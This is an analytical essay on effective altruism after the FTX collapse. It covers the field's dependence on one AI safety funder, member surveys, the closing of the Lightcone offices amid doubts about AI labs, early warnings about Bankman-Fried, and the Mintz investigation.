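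The 57% figure probably understates the dependence. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to individuals, got about 40% of its money from Open Philanthropy in 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund relied mainly on one donor, Jaan Tallinn. Including the estimated $32 million that AI companies spent on their own safety teams would lower Open Philanthropy's share to about 41%, but independent researchers could not apply for that money, and critics of those companies might not want it.

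Smaller funds could not fill the gap. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund expected that, over the next six months, it would fall about $450,000 a month short of what it could usefully spend. Its sister fund for movement-building expected a monthly shortfall of $550,000. Open Philanthropy had money, but its AI safety teams had too few people to assess grants. Because the field had one main funder, it depended on that funder's staff and opinions as well as its money.

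This became a practical problem in June 2024, when Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, would stop funding several smaller areas that made up less than 5% of its grants. Habryka, whose organisation lost support, argued that the effect would be much larger than the share of grants being cut, because grantees would avoid subjects that might embarrass the donors. Moskovitz replied that giving also uses a donor's attention and political influence, which were scarcer than money. Open Philanthropy hoped other donors would take over the areas Good Ventures was leaving.

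Both arguments are reasonable. Donors do not owe anyone a grant, and Moskovitz had already seen how a donor's reputation and the movement's could damage each other. But Habryka was worried about projects that nobody proposes and criticisms that nobody publishes, which do not appear in a grants database. In the spring of 2022, when there were still two big funders, Rosenfeld had made a similar point about people living on grants.

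### Attempts to diversify

Many people concluded that the movement should never again rely so heavily on one or two fortunes. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* counted five grantmaking bodies launched since the beginning of 2023, including the Meta Charity Funders. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* mentioned larger grants from new donors such as the Navigation Fund, backed by the crypto entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. It also told anyone who wanted to give $250,000 a year or more to contact Open Philanthropy for advice, so new donors may still have relied on an established funder's judgement.

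The change in total funding is hard to determine. *Historical EA funding data* (Rubens, 2025) combined grant records from Open Philanthropy, GiveWell, EA Funds and the Survival and Flourishing Fund with totals from an animal charity evaluator, removed duplicates and adjusted for inflation. The data seemed to show a steady decline since 2022, with money shifting from global health to AI and other long-term causes, but Rubens withdrew some of these observations after adding more sources. The figures also cover all of effective altruism, so even a clear trend would not show how concentrated AI safety funding was.

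Advice to diversify funding became common, and the number of funders grew. But there is no good evidence that this had made the field much less dependent on Open Philanthropy by the time the prospect of large gifts from Anthropic's staff changed the discussion.

### What members told the survey

*FTX community response survey results* (Moss and Sleegers, 2023) reported what effective altruists thought about FTX in December 2022. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the organisations in question, helped add the questions. Of the 3,567 people who took the main survey, 1,012 answered the section on FTX, and another 300 people answered a separate version, for a total of 1,312. About 80% of those who reached the section agreed to answer it, nearly the same as the 83% who had agreed to optional questions before the section existed.

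Respondents rated their current satisfaction with the community on a ten-point scale and tried to recall how satisfied they had been at the start of November. The average fell by 0.54 points, and the median from 8 to 7. *EA Survey 2022* gives a standard deviation of 1.66 for the answers, so the average fell by about a third of a standard deviation. The survey's summary called the drop "significant, but small". Some readers disagreed, pointing out that people rarely score a community they have chosen to join below 7, so half a point is a large part of the range people actually use.

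The answers about leaders were worse than those about ideas:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| The crisis gave me concerns about the movement's central organisations | 58% |
| The crisis gave me concerns about the community and its norms | 55% |
| The crisis gave me concerns about the leaders of those organisations | 48% |
| The crisis gave me concerns about the movement's principles or philosophy | 25% |
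| I am less likely to associate with effective altruism | 38% |
| I have substantially lost trust in public figures or leaders | 31% |

About 39% of respondents wanted the community to look very different and 42% did not, while 47% thought it had responded well so far and 21% disagreed. People who gave higher priority to long-term causes, including AI risk, reported fewer concerns and less desire for change than those who gave higher priority to poverty and mental health. The part of the movement that had received most of the Future Fund's money was therefore less shaken. More engaged members worried less about the philosophy but more about the organisations and their leaders, whom they presumably knew better.

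The main weakness of the 0.54-point figure is that it depends on memory, and someone who has just learned of a fraud may misremember how content they were before it. Moss and Sleegers could partly check this by comparing answers to the main survey by date, because it had opened before FTX fell. Satisfaction dropped there too, among both more and less engaged members. Early and late respondents may still have differed in other ways, and people who had left in disgust were unlikely to fill in a survey, so the size of the drop is uncertain even though its direction is fairly secure.

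A survey a year later gave direct evidence that memory could be unreliable. Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024) surveyed 398 people between December 2023 and early January for *Updates on community health survey results*. Those who had also answered in 2022 had then rated their satisfaction after the collapse at 7.4 on average, but now remembered it as 6.9. This 0.5-point difference is about as large as the effect measured in the first survey. The researchers suggested, more charitably, that people asked about the time "shortly after" the collapse were thinking of a low point some months later, when more had come out.

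Average satisfaction in the new survey was 6.77, compared with 6.99 in the weeks after the collapse. Trust in Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism had also fallen, and 46% wanted more change than they had seen, while 26% did not. But the sample was small and recruited partly through the EA Forum, and respondents from there were less satisfied than those recruited by email.

By then FTX was only one of several grievances. In early 2023 the movement had also faced scandals over sexual misconduct, an old racist email by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the purchase of a manor house near Oxford. Among people who explained their dissatisfaction, 13% named FTX as a very important reason and 4% named the previous month's crisis at OpenAI. More complained about which causes the movement favoured.

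### The dispute over a "collapse"

In October 2023 a forum member collected figures on people's behavior rather than their opinions. The effective altruism newsletter had gained about 289 subscribers each month before the collapse and lost about 153 each month afterwards. New Giving What We Can pledges fell about 70% from the year before. The number of people donating through EA Funds had risen year on year in every month since 2017, but it began to fall in December 2022 and was down about 20% by September 2023.

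It was less clear how much of this was due to FTX. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* had come out in August 2022 with a large publicity campaign, which made the following year look worse by comparison. Less money for outreach would also have slowed growth, even if nobody had thought worse of the movement. An 80,000 Hours staff member reported that the organization's own figures had dipped and then held up much better, and thought growth was returning to normal after an exceptional year. The review's author replied that several of the longest data series were not growing at all. Another commenter thought the comparison if anything understated the slowdown, because the surge of public interest in AI in 2023 should have brought in more people.

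Around the same time, a long-standing member published an essay that took the movement's "reputational collapse" for granted and argued that work on AI and other existential risks should rely less on effective altruism for recruits. Several commenters asked for evidence of this collapse. Surveys of outsiders had found very little sign of it, mainly because few had heard of effective altruism. Of 233 university students who had heard of it, only 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. Among American adults who knew of the movement, about 1% mentioned FTX.

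The essay gave several reasons for doubt. People who knew least about the movement could not show how it looked to people considering joining it. The few Americans who knew of both the movement and FTX had a much lower opinion of the movement, though the sample was tiny. The trial, a book by Michael Lewis and several planned films would also spread the story. One commenter recalled that public interest in the blood-testing company Theranos took off only when podcasts and television series about it appeared, years after journalists had exposed its fraud.

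The disagreement was partly about the word "collapse", which one critic took to mean damage beyond repair and the author used to mean a change large enough to affect recruitment. The author was probably right in the weaker sense, since the figures for newsletters, pledges and donors all worsened together. Later figures do not support the stronger meaning. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) reported in 2026 that engagement with its programmes declined moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20–25% in 2025. Attendance at its main conferences rose from 2,294 to 2,943. However, CEA was measuring its own programmes, and it had increased its marketing spending from a low base. The number of people logging in to the EA Forum rose by only 1%.

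Satisfaction also recovered, or perhaps never fell as far as the small survey suggested. Average satisfaction in the EA Survey was 7.26 in 2020, 7.16 in 2022 and 7.11 in 2024, a decline that is not statistically significant. The 2022 average combines answers from before and after the FTX collapse, so it hides the sharper fall within that year. In 2024, about 86% of respondents thought they would probably still be involved in three years, but the survey could not reach people who had already left.

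Satisfaction with the community does not necessarily imply trust in its leaders, and the published 2024 results on satisfaction do not include the earlier question about lost trust. Robinson, writing for Effective Ventures in October 2024, acknowledged that some people had felt "confused, abandoned, or betrayed" by leaders and institutions. Newcomers may account for part of the recovery in satisfaction. Members who joined in 2024 gave the community an average rating of 7.55, compared with 6.25 among those who joined before 2010. Longer-standing members were already less satisfied before FTX, so the fraud alone does not explain the gap. But with newcomers more satisfied, the average can hold steady while people who were members in 2022 remain unhappy.

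## The closing of the Lightcone offices and doubts about the AI labs

Most people who answered the FTX survey still had confidence in the movement's principles, even if they trusted its organisations less. Oliver Habryka was more critical. Lightcone's Berkeley offices were meant to help the whole community get more done, and after FTX he was no longer sure that doing so was good for the world. In late January 2023 he and his colleague Ben Pace told the people who worked there that the offices would close on 24 March. They later published these messages, which they had written quickly for people they knew, as *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023). Habryka said more than once that he was unsure of the details.

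### A well-used office

The offices opened in August 2021. Habryka estimated that 500 to 600 people used them, including guests and partygoers, and that more than 100 had roughly permanent access. Rent cost about $70,000 a month, and food and drink another $35,000. With staff and contractors, the total was about $1.4 million a year. Lightcone also rented a second floor for five or six months, so Habryka put the cost of the whole project closer to $3 million.

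In February, Habryka told Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher who had free use of the office, why he had wanted one. The interview, *Filan Cabinet Podcast with Oliver Habryka Transcript* (2023), describes independent researchers who worked alone at home on a very hard problem, with almost no guidance. Habryka guessed that 60–70% of them became depressed or severely anxious, and he thought colleagues and a place to go would help. The offices apparently did help some people. One researcher who spent a summer there thought they had learned more than three times as fast as they did elsewhere.

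Pace said money had little to do with the closure, since he expected Open Philanthropy would have kept funding the offices. The offices were doing roughly what Lightcone had built them to do, but Habryka had begun to doubt whether the work they supported was worth speeding up.

### What Habryka believed before the collapse

Much of his case predated the FTX scandal. In October 2022 he had written a long list of reasons he felt gloomy about AI safety, which he reposted in January to explain the closure. He thought that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, would make unsafe systems look safe and attract more money to AI. He suspected that many researchers mainly wanted to make the field look legitimate, and that others called their work safety research because the label brought them credit among effective altruists. It also seemed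 to him that warnings about powerful AI had made people more eager to build it.

Other items were about the community. Influential people had privately asked him to delete or moderate LessWrong posts, including one about OpenAI not taking safety very seriously, without arguing against them in public. He regretted giving in to pressure to keep interesting but socially awkward people out of the offices. He already worried that much of the work to expand effective altruism and AI safety, including his own, did more harm than good. He also suspected he was rationalising, because people who feel alienated when their surroundings become more professional often invent fancy reasons for preferring the old ways.

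The October list doesn't mention FTX or Anthropic, and Habryka kept expanding despite it. Lightcone was buying the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down Berkeley hotel, with a loan of about $16.5 million from Jaan Tallinn, and planned to move the offices there. By Habryka's account, the purchase agreement dates from 8 November 2022, the day Bankman-Fried was assuring people on Twitter that FTX had the money. Habryka evidently did not yet see his doubts as a reason to stop, although the date does not prove he had put them aside, since a purchase like this takes time to arrange.

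By late January he wanted a "clean break". He wrote that his trust in the community had been falling for a year, "with a substantial boost by the FTX collapse". The collapse gave him a new reason to doubt the honesty of the people he was helping, and it seems to have made him decide to act on a worry he had had for months.

### From one fraud to a common pattern

Habryka had thought the offices were valuable because he assumed the community was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. On that assumption, fixing the community's practical problems and speeding up its work was an excellent use of his time, but if the assumption was wrong, he would be helping it move faster in the wrong direction. This part of his argument is hard to dispute, although one commenter pointed out that an office helps some parts of a community much more than others, so it could still do good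 in a community that did harm overall.

He then argued that FTX was unusual mainly in its size. Its causes seemed to him close to normal for the community, which he described as not strict about honesty and as often pushing plans that only naive consequentialism could justify.

When Filan asked for examples, Habryka drew mostly on his time at the Centre for Effective Altruism, where he had worked years earlier and been depressed for a year and a half. He said that the charity had announced and largely carried out a merger with Giving What We Can in the week of its main conference. He guessed that the leaders had picked a time when the people likely to object would be busy. He also said that some colleagues had secretly reported to a manager at another organisation, Leverage Research, and had lied about it. He was most disturbed by how little anyone seemed to mind.

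This account comes from one unhappy former employee, Habryka, who later changed his mind about part of it. After comparing memories with MacAskill, he withdrew some of what he had written on the EA Forum about MacAskill's conduct in that period and concluded that other people had misled them both. A commenter under *Podcast with Oli Habryka on LessWrong Lightcone*, the forum's thread about the interview, thought the charity had become much less deceptive after Open Philanthropy stepped in, though still not very principled. If so, the stories are weaker evidence about the community of 2023.

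Filan raised a different objection, that FTX was not really an effective altruist organisation because its business was letting people trade. Habryka answered that FTX had also run the Future Fund, whose staff spent about half their time at FTX's offices in the Bahamas. He said the fund probably could not have made a grant Bankman-Fried opposed, and that he saw no reason to think the community had caught everyone who behaved like this.

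A similar argument had taken place on the EA Forum, in a thread started by Quadratic Reciprocity, a pseudonymous member who wanted people to take seriously the possibility that the movement did more harm than good. One commenter insisted that effective altruism had not caused the fraud, because Bankman-Fried would have been about as likely to cheat without it. The commenter argued that the rationalists would not be responsible if Yudkowsky robbed a bank. Habryka replied that anyone who takes some credit for Moskovitz's donations has to take some of the blame for Bankman-Fried's fraud. He quoted Singh, who had said before the collapse that Alameda "couldn't have taken off without EA". The commenter conceded the point about whether FTX would have existed without effective altruism, but still denied that the movement was responsible for what Bankman-Fried did.

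They were arguing about two different things, because a community can help a dishonest person without having made him dishonest. For someone deciding whether to keep an office open, helping such a person is bad enough. Pace described how it might happen again if a clever, charming person with terrible ethics got into the office through a good reputation, recruited idealists and used them for something corrupt. Pace expected that Bankman-Fried could have worked in the offices if they had existed when Alameda was starting up and he had asked.

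So Habryka had good reason to think the community could be exploited again, but much less evidence that dishonesty was normal within it. One large fraud and several disputed stories about a single charity do not show how common dishonesty was, and he did not compare the community with other movements or professions.

### Trusting Anthropic's leaders

Habryka treated FTX as one case among several, and then turned to Anthropic. As he understood it, the company planned to build advanced AI itself so that it would have a say when AI became dangerous, and then to be more careful than its competitors. This was the inside strategy on a very large scale. He thought it might work, but that it relied on trusting the people in charge, and he wrote that he had only "marginally better ability" to judge their moral character than that of FTX's leaders. Without that trust, he argued, the community was just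 adding another competitor to an arms race. He made this comparison less than three months after the bankruptcy, before anyone else in this debate.

Habryka's point was about himself and others like him, who had met FTX's leaders and failed to see what they were doing. He did not accuse Anthropic's leaders of dishonesty. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20% of company leaders are untrustworthy. An observer approves of 90% of the trustworthy ones and 80% of the untrustworthy ones, who are good at seeming decent. Out of 100 leaders, the observer approves of 72 trustworthy and 16 untrustworthy ones. The chance that an approved leader is untrustworthy is therefore 16 in 88, or about 18%, which is hardly better than the 20% chance for any leader. Someone whose judgement is this poor should rely very little on having met a chief executive and liked him.

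This part of the argument seems right, and FTX is a good reason to accept it. But it supports only caution about Anthropic, because having weak evidence of a company's good character doesn't show that its character is bad. Observers can also judge a company by who can overrule its leaders and whether they keep their public promises. MacAskill later came to think that FTX's governance was more informative than its founder's character, and this probably applies to an AI company too. One commenter who agreed with Habryka wanted to know who really held power at the leading companies and what they believed about the risks. As far as the commenter knew, nobody had studied this in detail.

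The final step in Habryka's argument was too quick. A company whose leaders are no better than average might still publish useful safety research or push its rivals to do more. In his messages, he hardly addresses whether this would outweigh the extra competition. His reasoning drew on his belief that people from the community had played a large part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the world might be better off without any of them.

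Habryka also criticized OpenAI, though less for its leaders' character. He told Filan that the company had used its publicity to change what "AI alignment" meant, so that a well-behaved product could count as progress on the problem of AI killing everyone. He called this deceptive but admitted that the community had made it easy. Around 2015, its members had looked for a term that would not alarm people and chose one that sounded harmless until someone explained it.

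### Pace's reasons

Pace agreed with the decision, but for different reasons. He wrote afterwards that for most of the offices' last six months he had still thought they were worth running, and had wanted to leave mainly because he hoped to do something better with his time. He said Habryka doubted whether the offices were helping at all.

Some of Pace's reasons were practical. Running an office meant committing for a long time to give people a basic resource and stay out of their way, which left little room for experiments. Trainees from SERI MATS, a programme for new alignment researchers, had stayed for two and a half months, and he thought a four-day workshop would have been a better way to find the few who deserved more support. He was also disappointed that people had not put more of themselves into the office. He could think of few new collaborations except between people who had long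 known each other.

Pace's main complaint about the wider community was careerism. He thought many newcomers had come for an interesting, well-paid job among pleasant people, or because they had noticed that someone was handing out money on trust. A person he interviewed at the office often could not tell whether a newcomer was curious about some research or was working out how to get rewarded. Another visitor was looking for "the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano", but when Pace asked which of Yudkowsky's qualities they wanted, they did not know much about him. These stories resemble what CitizenTen and Kuhn had written the previous spring. Pace's account is stronger evidence than theirs because he had watched people up close for a year and a half, but it is still anecdotal.

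He admitted that Lightcone had made things worse. It was meant to invite people whose work it respected, but for the past year he had mostly gone by whether a person or organisation was in good standing, which could mean little more than having a large grant from Open Philanthropy or FTX. Access to the office then gave them more standing.

Pace also objected to where the community's resources went. FTX, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Centre for Effective Altruism and MacAskill's career as a public intellectual had all prospered, but he did not think any of them reflected the values he cared about. He said that older institutions that did reflect those values had closed or lost support, including the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and two rationalist organisations in Berkeley, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center for Applied Rationality.

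An EA Forum commenter who had been a philosopher at Oxford in the movement's early days, and who admitted to being biased, noticed a problem with this list. Habryka believed that talking about AI risk had sped up the development of AI. If he was right, the organisations that had talked about it longest, above all MIRI, bore much of the blame, whereas MacAskill and the Centre for Effective Altruism had also raised money for malaria nets. Pace could reply that he was judging honesty and clear thinking rather than results, but the decision to close the offices was supposed to be about results, and by that measure those he favoured did badly.

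### Whether the office itself did harm

The commenter who wrote the most detailed reply on LessWrong went through the messages point by point and repeatedly asked what they had to do with an office. The commenter said that training models on the internet might be a bad idea, but that people eating lunch together in Berkeley had not caused it. The commenter also complained that Habryka and Pace had listed only possible harms, which makes almost any project look bad.

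One of Lightcone's two answers was that a huge part of what the offices did was lead people to work at OpenAI and Anthropic and support those companies in other ways. If this is true, it connects the offices directly to Habryka's worry. But neither he nor Pace published a count of how many people had gone to work at the two companies, or tried to estimate how many would have gone anyway.

Pace gave the other answer, which was an analogy. Someone in a well-run department of a large company may be proud of the department's work, but if the chief executive is stealing or the product is harmful, that person is still helping to keep the company going. The analogy is fair for Lightcone's office, which admitted people largely by their standing in the community. It would be less fair for an office that chose its members strictly by their work, and a commenter asked why Lightcone had not done that.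 Pace explained that the team had been trying to serve the whole movement and did not think it was up to them to decide who belonged.

Commenters also disagreed about how hard it is to make AI safe. One had cut their estimate of an AI catastrophe from 80% to between 1% and 10%, and concluded that Lightcone's influence had been large and good. Another objected that an easy problem doesn't make Lightcone's contribution to solving it any better. A third explained the connection by pointing out that the offices had helped train people who do practical work on current AI systems. If such work is enough to make AI safe, its benefits probably outweigh any harm from speeding up AI, but if the problem is much harder, the work still speeds up AI and brings little benefit. In another discussion, a commenter made a more general claim, that "most statements about the value of EA are technically also AI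 forecasts."

People also disagreed about who counted as part of the field. Habryka had written that a substantial fraction of alignment researchers were mainly trying to make the subject look legitimate. One reader put the figure at only 10–20%, while Habryka was inclined to include nearly all of DeepMind's safety researchers. One of those researchers replied that much of their own work did have this aim, and that they were happy to defend it, but called it "pretty wild" to apply the description to the whole team. Another commenter suspected that the two sides were counting different groups. Including everyone with a safety grant, along with the Anthropic staff who work on making its models more capable, gives a much gloomier picture than including only people who publish alignment research. The commenter did not think this explained the whole gap.

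After these exchanges, Habryka's case for closing the offices still looks reasonable, mainly because it did not depend on showing that they had done harm. He wrote only that the chance of harm was high enough that he could not justify putting so much effort into helping the community grow "pretty indiscriminately". That is reason enough for someone with other uses for his time to stop, but it does not show that other people should stop too.

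### Lighthaven and the offices that replaced Lightcone's

Three organisations had used Lightcone as their main office. One of them, the research group FAR AI, opened a replacement in downtown Berkeley the same month. According to *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space*, the new office soon had about 30 members, mostly from four organisations. *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023) reported about 40 by December. Open Philanthropy supported it from the start and later recommended another $1.7 million over three years, according to Good Ventures. That is about $570,000 a year, well under half of what Lightcone's offices had cost. The closure therefore changed how Habryka and Pace spent their time much more than it slowed the community down.

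Lightcone kept the hotel. Habryka told Filan that selling it would cost about $2 million in fees and losses, whereas he could rent another office within three months if he changed his mind. He wanted to hold events there, see which groups he liked, and add perhaps one regular member a month, whereas he had invited 200 people to the old offices in the first week. The hotel became Lighthaven, a venue for conferences and training programmes.

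By early 2025 Lighthaven was a priority for Lightcone, and a reader asked whether it was just a more expensive version of what Habryka had called possibly harmful. Lightcone replied that Lighthaven charges for most things, so people have less reason to flatter their hosts. Lighthaven had 10 to 20 permanent residents, including the Lightcone team, and its big events brought in people from outside the community. Pace added that the team had never stopped believing in physical spaces and regretted only whom the first one had served. He quoted a 2023 message in which he imagined something like a permanent festival with a small office attached.

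These changes address most of Pace's complaints about careerists and Habryka's about status. They do less to address the doubts about the AI companies. Lighthaven has hosted MATS, the training programme whose participants had used the old offices, and charging for a room does not affect where the people who use it go to work afterwards.

Others saw closeness to the companies as an advantage. In *100-200 person coworking & events space in SF* (January 2025), a proposal addressed to Open Philanthropy's staff, the prediction-market company Manifold praised the Berkeley venues but argued for San Francisco because Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters there. The space would have been at least as large as the one Habryka had closed, and would have brought together effective altruists, safety researchers and technology startups.

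People continued to compare FTX and Anthropic after the offices closed. On the EA Forum, one commenter thanked Habryka for voicing the comparison and said that such worries needed to be heard more loudly. In a later argument over whether effective altruists had cost the world more money than they had made, a defender of the movement contrasted the two companies, counting Anthropic as $4 billion of value created against the deposits FTX had lost. An opponent accepted the accounting but thought that money earned by "building doomsday machines" should be counted with the losses. The comparison came up again in 2026, in the debate about gifts from Anthropic's staff.

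Habryka's broader claim, that helping the community grow may do harm, remains contested. Lightcone changed its work because of it, but Open Philanthropy and the other groups that set up offices continued as before, and few of them seem to have responded publicly.

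## Who had been warned, and the dispute over an investigation

Habryka had concluded that he was a poor judge of people like FTX's leaders. In March 2023, TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* reported that people more powerful than Habryka had heard explicit complaints about Bankman-Fried years earlier. They included MacAskill, Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, who later ran the Future Fund. Members of the movement asked what these leaders had heard and what they had done about it, and some were still asking well over a year later.

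### The split at Alameda

Bankman-Fried started Alameda in autumn 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, who had been chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). They planned to give half the profits to effective altruist causes. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent the firm $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency Ether. Naia Bouscal, an engineer there, told TIME that almost everyone who joined early was an effective altruist.

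Within months the managers wanted Bankman-Fried out. In April 2018 they offered to buy his share if he resigned as chief executive, and threatened to leave if he refused. He listened in silence, walked out and turned them down the next day. The managers resigned, and about half of the 30 employees left.

In a document they prepared for the meeting, the managers accused him of gross negligence, of misreporting numbers and of not telling investors about poor results. They wrote that he would lie "for his own gain" and that they did not trust him to meet investors alone. TIME's sources added that he had agreed to hold 40% of the company but registered himself as its sole owner, and that he had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. Bouscal said Alameda had no clear record of its trades and did not know how much money it had.

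Ben West, who left at the same time and blamed Bankman-Fried for the firm's troubles, remembered some of this differently. In *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, West (2023) recalled being free to tell applicants not to join, and being paid fairly in cash for shares that nobody had yet promised in writing. West thought the story about the 40% was probably more complicated than TIME's version, but agreed that the bookkeeping was bad and called it a big area where West could plausibly have made better predictions about FTX.

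Some readers took from Michael Lewis's book *Going Infinite* that the managers had left because Bankman-Fried would not tell investors about a missing $4 million. One person who resigned checked the agenda for the meeting and found that the issue was not on it. People had left for several reasons, none of which explains the split on its own.

None of them told TIME they had warned of a specific crime or foreseen anything on the scale of what happened. Prosecutors said the fraud began in 2019, after these people had left.

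### Who heard what

Four people with knowledge of the conversations told TIME that Mac Aulay and others had warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky, both before and after the April meeting. Mac Aulay complained about Bankman-Fried's honesty, the ownership dispute and the relationships. At least three people cautioned MacAskill personally in 2018 and 2019. One of them wrote in an email, which TIME read, that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor".

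MacAskill gave his account in April 2024, on two podcasts and in *Personal reflections on FTX*. He said he had learned of the dispute only afterwards, from people who described Bankman-Fried as reckless, uninterested in management and always wanting to double down. He considered the most reliable source to be an Alameda investor who had put in less money after the split but had not pulled out.

The two accounts differ on when MacAskill heard the complaints and on what they were about. Everything on his list concerns Bankman-Fried's competence as a manager, while TIME's sources said they had also complained about his ethics. AnonymousEAForumAccount (2024), in *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF*, pointed out that MacAskill had never denied hearing ethical complaints, so his statements could be true and still misleading. MacAskill had shown a draft to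 several people who left Alameda or cut their investment, and they called it accurate. Their response is good evidence that what he included is accurate, but it doesn't rule out omissions.

Bouscal also told TIME that MacAskill had "basically threatened" Mac Aulay in a phone call in late 2018. MacAskill remembered a heated conversation about a different matter, and said that the other person did not believe he had meant to intimidate them. AnonymousEAForumAccount wanted to hear from Mac Aulay directly, which would settle more than either second-hand report.

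CEA had more reason than other organisations to look into the complaints, because Bankman-Fried sat on its board. He was also one of its biggest donors and had briefly worked there as director of development just before founding Alameda. A week after FTX's bankruptcy, Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* reported that the charity's trustees had considered allegations about his business practices and taken no action. TIME reported that an internal investigation took place in 2019, conducted partly by MacAskill. The two reports may describe the same episode. MacAskill mentions neither the trustees' discussion nor the investigation in his post, but he wrote that the investor saw no need to remove Bankman-Fried from the board. A CEA employee did suggest that Bankman-Fried leave, partly because the charity now employed former Alameda staff who were unhappy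 with him. He agreed to step down in mid-2019, when CEA began to reform its board.

The last known warning came in July 2022. According to the New Yorker, someone told a private Slack group of the movement's leaders that a government official was investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime, and that his reputation might get "much, much worse". A member of the group recalled few replies, most of which just thanked the sender. MacAskill said he did not remember seeing the message. As AnonymousEAForumAccount observed two years later, no leader had publicly said who read it or whether anyone acted on it.

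### What the warnings would have justified

Anyone who heard the complaints of 2018 could have learned that Bankman-Fried ran a company badly and that several close colleagues thought he lied. They could not have learned that FTX would lend its customers' deposits to Alameda, because FTX did not exist yet. The fair question is therefore what someone who knew of the complaints should have done in 2021 and 2022, when he became the movement's most prominent donor.

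MacAskill argued in his defence that events had seemed to refute the critics. They had expected Alameda to fail, but Alameda and FTX made billions and attracted leading investors. Some of those who had resigned went on to advise the Future Fund, accept its grants or keep much of their savings on FTX. One of those most hostile to Bankman-Fried told MacAskill just after the collapse that they too had come to see the split as an ordinary quarrel between founders. Another former employee wrote in a private document that Bankman-Fried had "comprehensively won" their biggest disagreements, and that continuing to criticise him would have meant refusing to learn from being wrong.

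A commenter called this evidence "completely meaningless" because the people who reconciled with FTX were gaining access to its money. The objection is sound for those who took grants or advisory roles, but much weaker for those who left their savings on the exchange, since people are unlikely to do that to please a donor. They evidently did not expect Bankman-Fried to lose or steal their deposits.

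But the success of FTX showed only that Bankman-Fried could make money, which his former colleagues had doubted, and not that he told investors the truth, since dishonest people can also get rich. MacAskill seems to have discounted all the colleagues' complaints because their prediction about profits was wrong, and some of the colleagues say they did the same.

Other members had kept worrying. One commented on MacAskill's post that in November 2021 they had put the chance of FTX losing customers' money at 10% a year, though they were thinking of hackers and bad investments, not fraud. They lowered the estimate to 5% in March 2022, and later lost some of their own savings in the bankruptcy. They had argued against putting FTX's name on the Future Fund. They had also told one person several worrying things they knew, but later found that this person had forgotten most of them.

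A 10% annual risk comes to about 19% over two years. That is a good reason for a charity not to spend a grant before it arrives, though not a reason to refuse one. Robinson later admitted that in 2022 some projects at Effective Ventures (EV) had spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid.

The warnings also gave leaders a reason to be more reserved in public. In 2022, when Elon Musk was buying Twitter, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill answered, "Very much so!" Anyone who had spoken to the people who left Alameda could have made the introduction without vouching for him.

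West concluded instead that better attention to warning signs is a fragile defence on its own, and wanted to add checks that run by default and depend less on someone noticing a problem first. EV adopted something like this after the collapse. It now checks the background of everyone likely to give it more than $50,000 and keeps a list of people whose money it will not accept. Robinson doubted that this would have exposed FTX, because the screening service relies mostly on court cases and published reports of misconduct. He thought exposing it would have required at least a financial audit by experts.

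### The Mintz investigation and MacAskill's silence

Demands for an inquiry began soon after the bankruptcy. In *CEA/EV + OP + RP should engage an independent investigator*, forum member Tyrone-Jay Barugh (2022) asked CEA, EV, Open Philanthropy and Rethink Priorities to hire an outsider to find out whether any leader had known of the fraud. Barugh wanted this done quickly, before anyone with something to hide could destroy evidence or spread a false story.

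EV hired the law firm Mintz before the end of the year. It wanted to prepare for possible lawsuits, to show its British regulator that it took the matter seriously, and to learn whether any of its people had done something that warranted removing them from their positions. Meanwhile, it required its staff and trustees to get approval for anything they said publicly about FTX.

MacAskill was then an EV trustee. His own lawyers had told him to say nothing, and his advisers expected things to be clearer by January, but they kept moving the date. By March 2023 he felt ready to publish a blog post, but Mintz objected so strongly that, as he remembers it, the firm said it might resign from the investigation if he did. Its lawyers feared that his recollections would influence what other witnesses told them. When TIME sent him detailed questions that month, he declined to answer for the same reason.

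Mintz finished its investigation in September 2023, after dozens of interviews and a review of tens of thousands of messages and documents. In December, Effective Ventures (EV) announced the main finding, that there was no evidence anyone at EV had known of the fraud. Jason Halperin, who led the investigation and had been a federal prosecutor for 11 years, confirmed this on the EA Forum. He added that three of Bankman-Fried's colleagues had testified at the trial that only they and he knew. EV published nothing else from the investigation, saying that publishing more could reveal what people had said in confidence and waive its attorney-client privilege. The legal fees for the investigation and related work came to more than $750,000.

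The finding is credible, particularly since the testimony agrees with it. But EV's announcement did not address TIME's report that leaders had ignored complaints about Bankman-Fried's character. TIME had not accused anyone at EV of knowing about the fraud.

There were serious arguments for keeping quiet. At first EV did not know how much of FTX's money it had, and the estate's lawyers could have exploited any mistake. About a dozen projects shared EV's legal risks, so a trustee who spoke freely about FTX could have cost an unrelated project its funding. MacAskill also worried about provoking lawsuits against other people, who had not agreed to take that risk. A commenter on his post thought a determined plaintiff could make leaders answer embarrassing questions under oath, even if they had done nothing illegal.

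The same commenter noted that this could also be a reason to speak, because a clear denial makes a lawsuit less attractive. Others disagreed about the movement's reputation. One, with 20 years at a multinational company, thought leaders should present the movement as one of Bankman-Fried's victims and avoid admitting mistakes, which the public would confuse with guilt. Another replied that few outsiders would believe this without evidence, and that companies which stay silent in a crisis usually get rid of everyone close to the scandal, fairly or not. The movement had not got rid of MacAskill and Beckstead, so it could hardly cite normal crisis management as a reason to avoid an inquiry.

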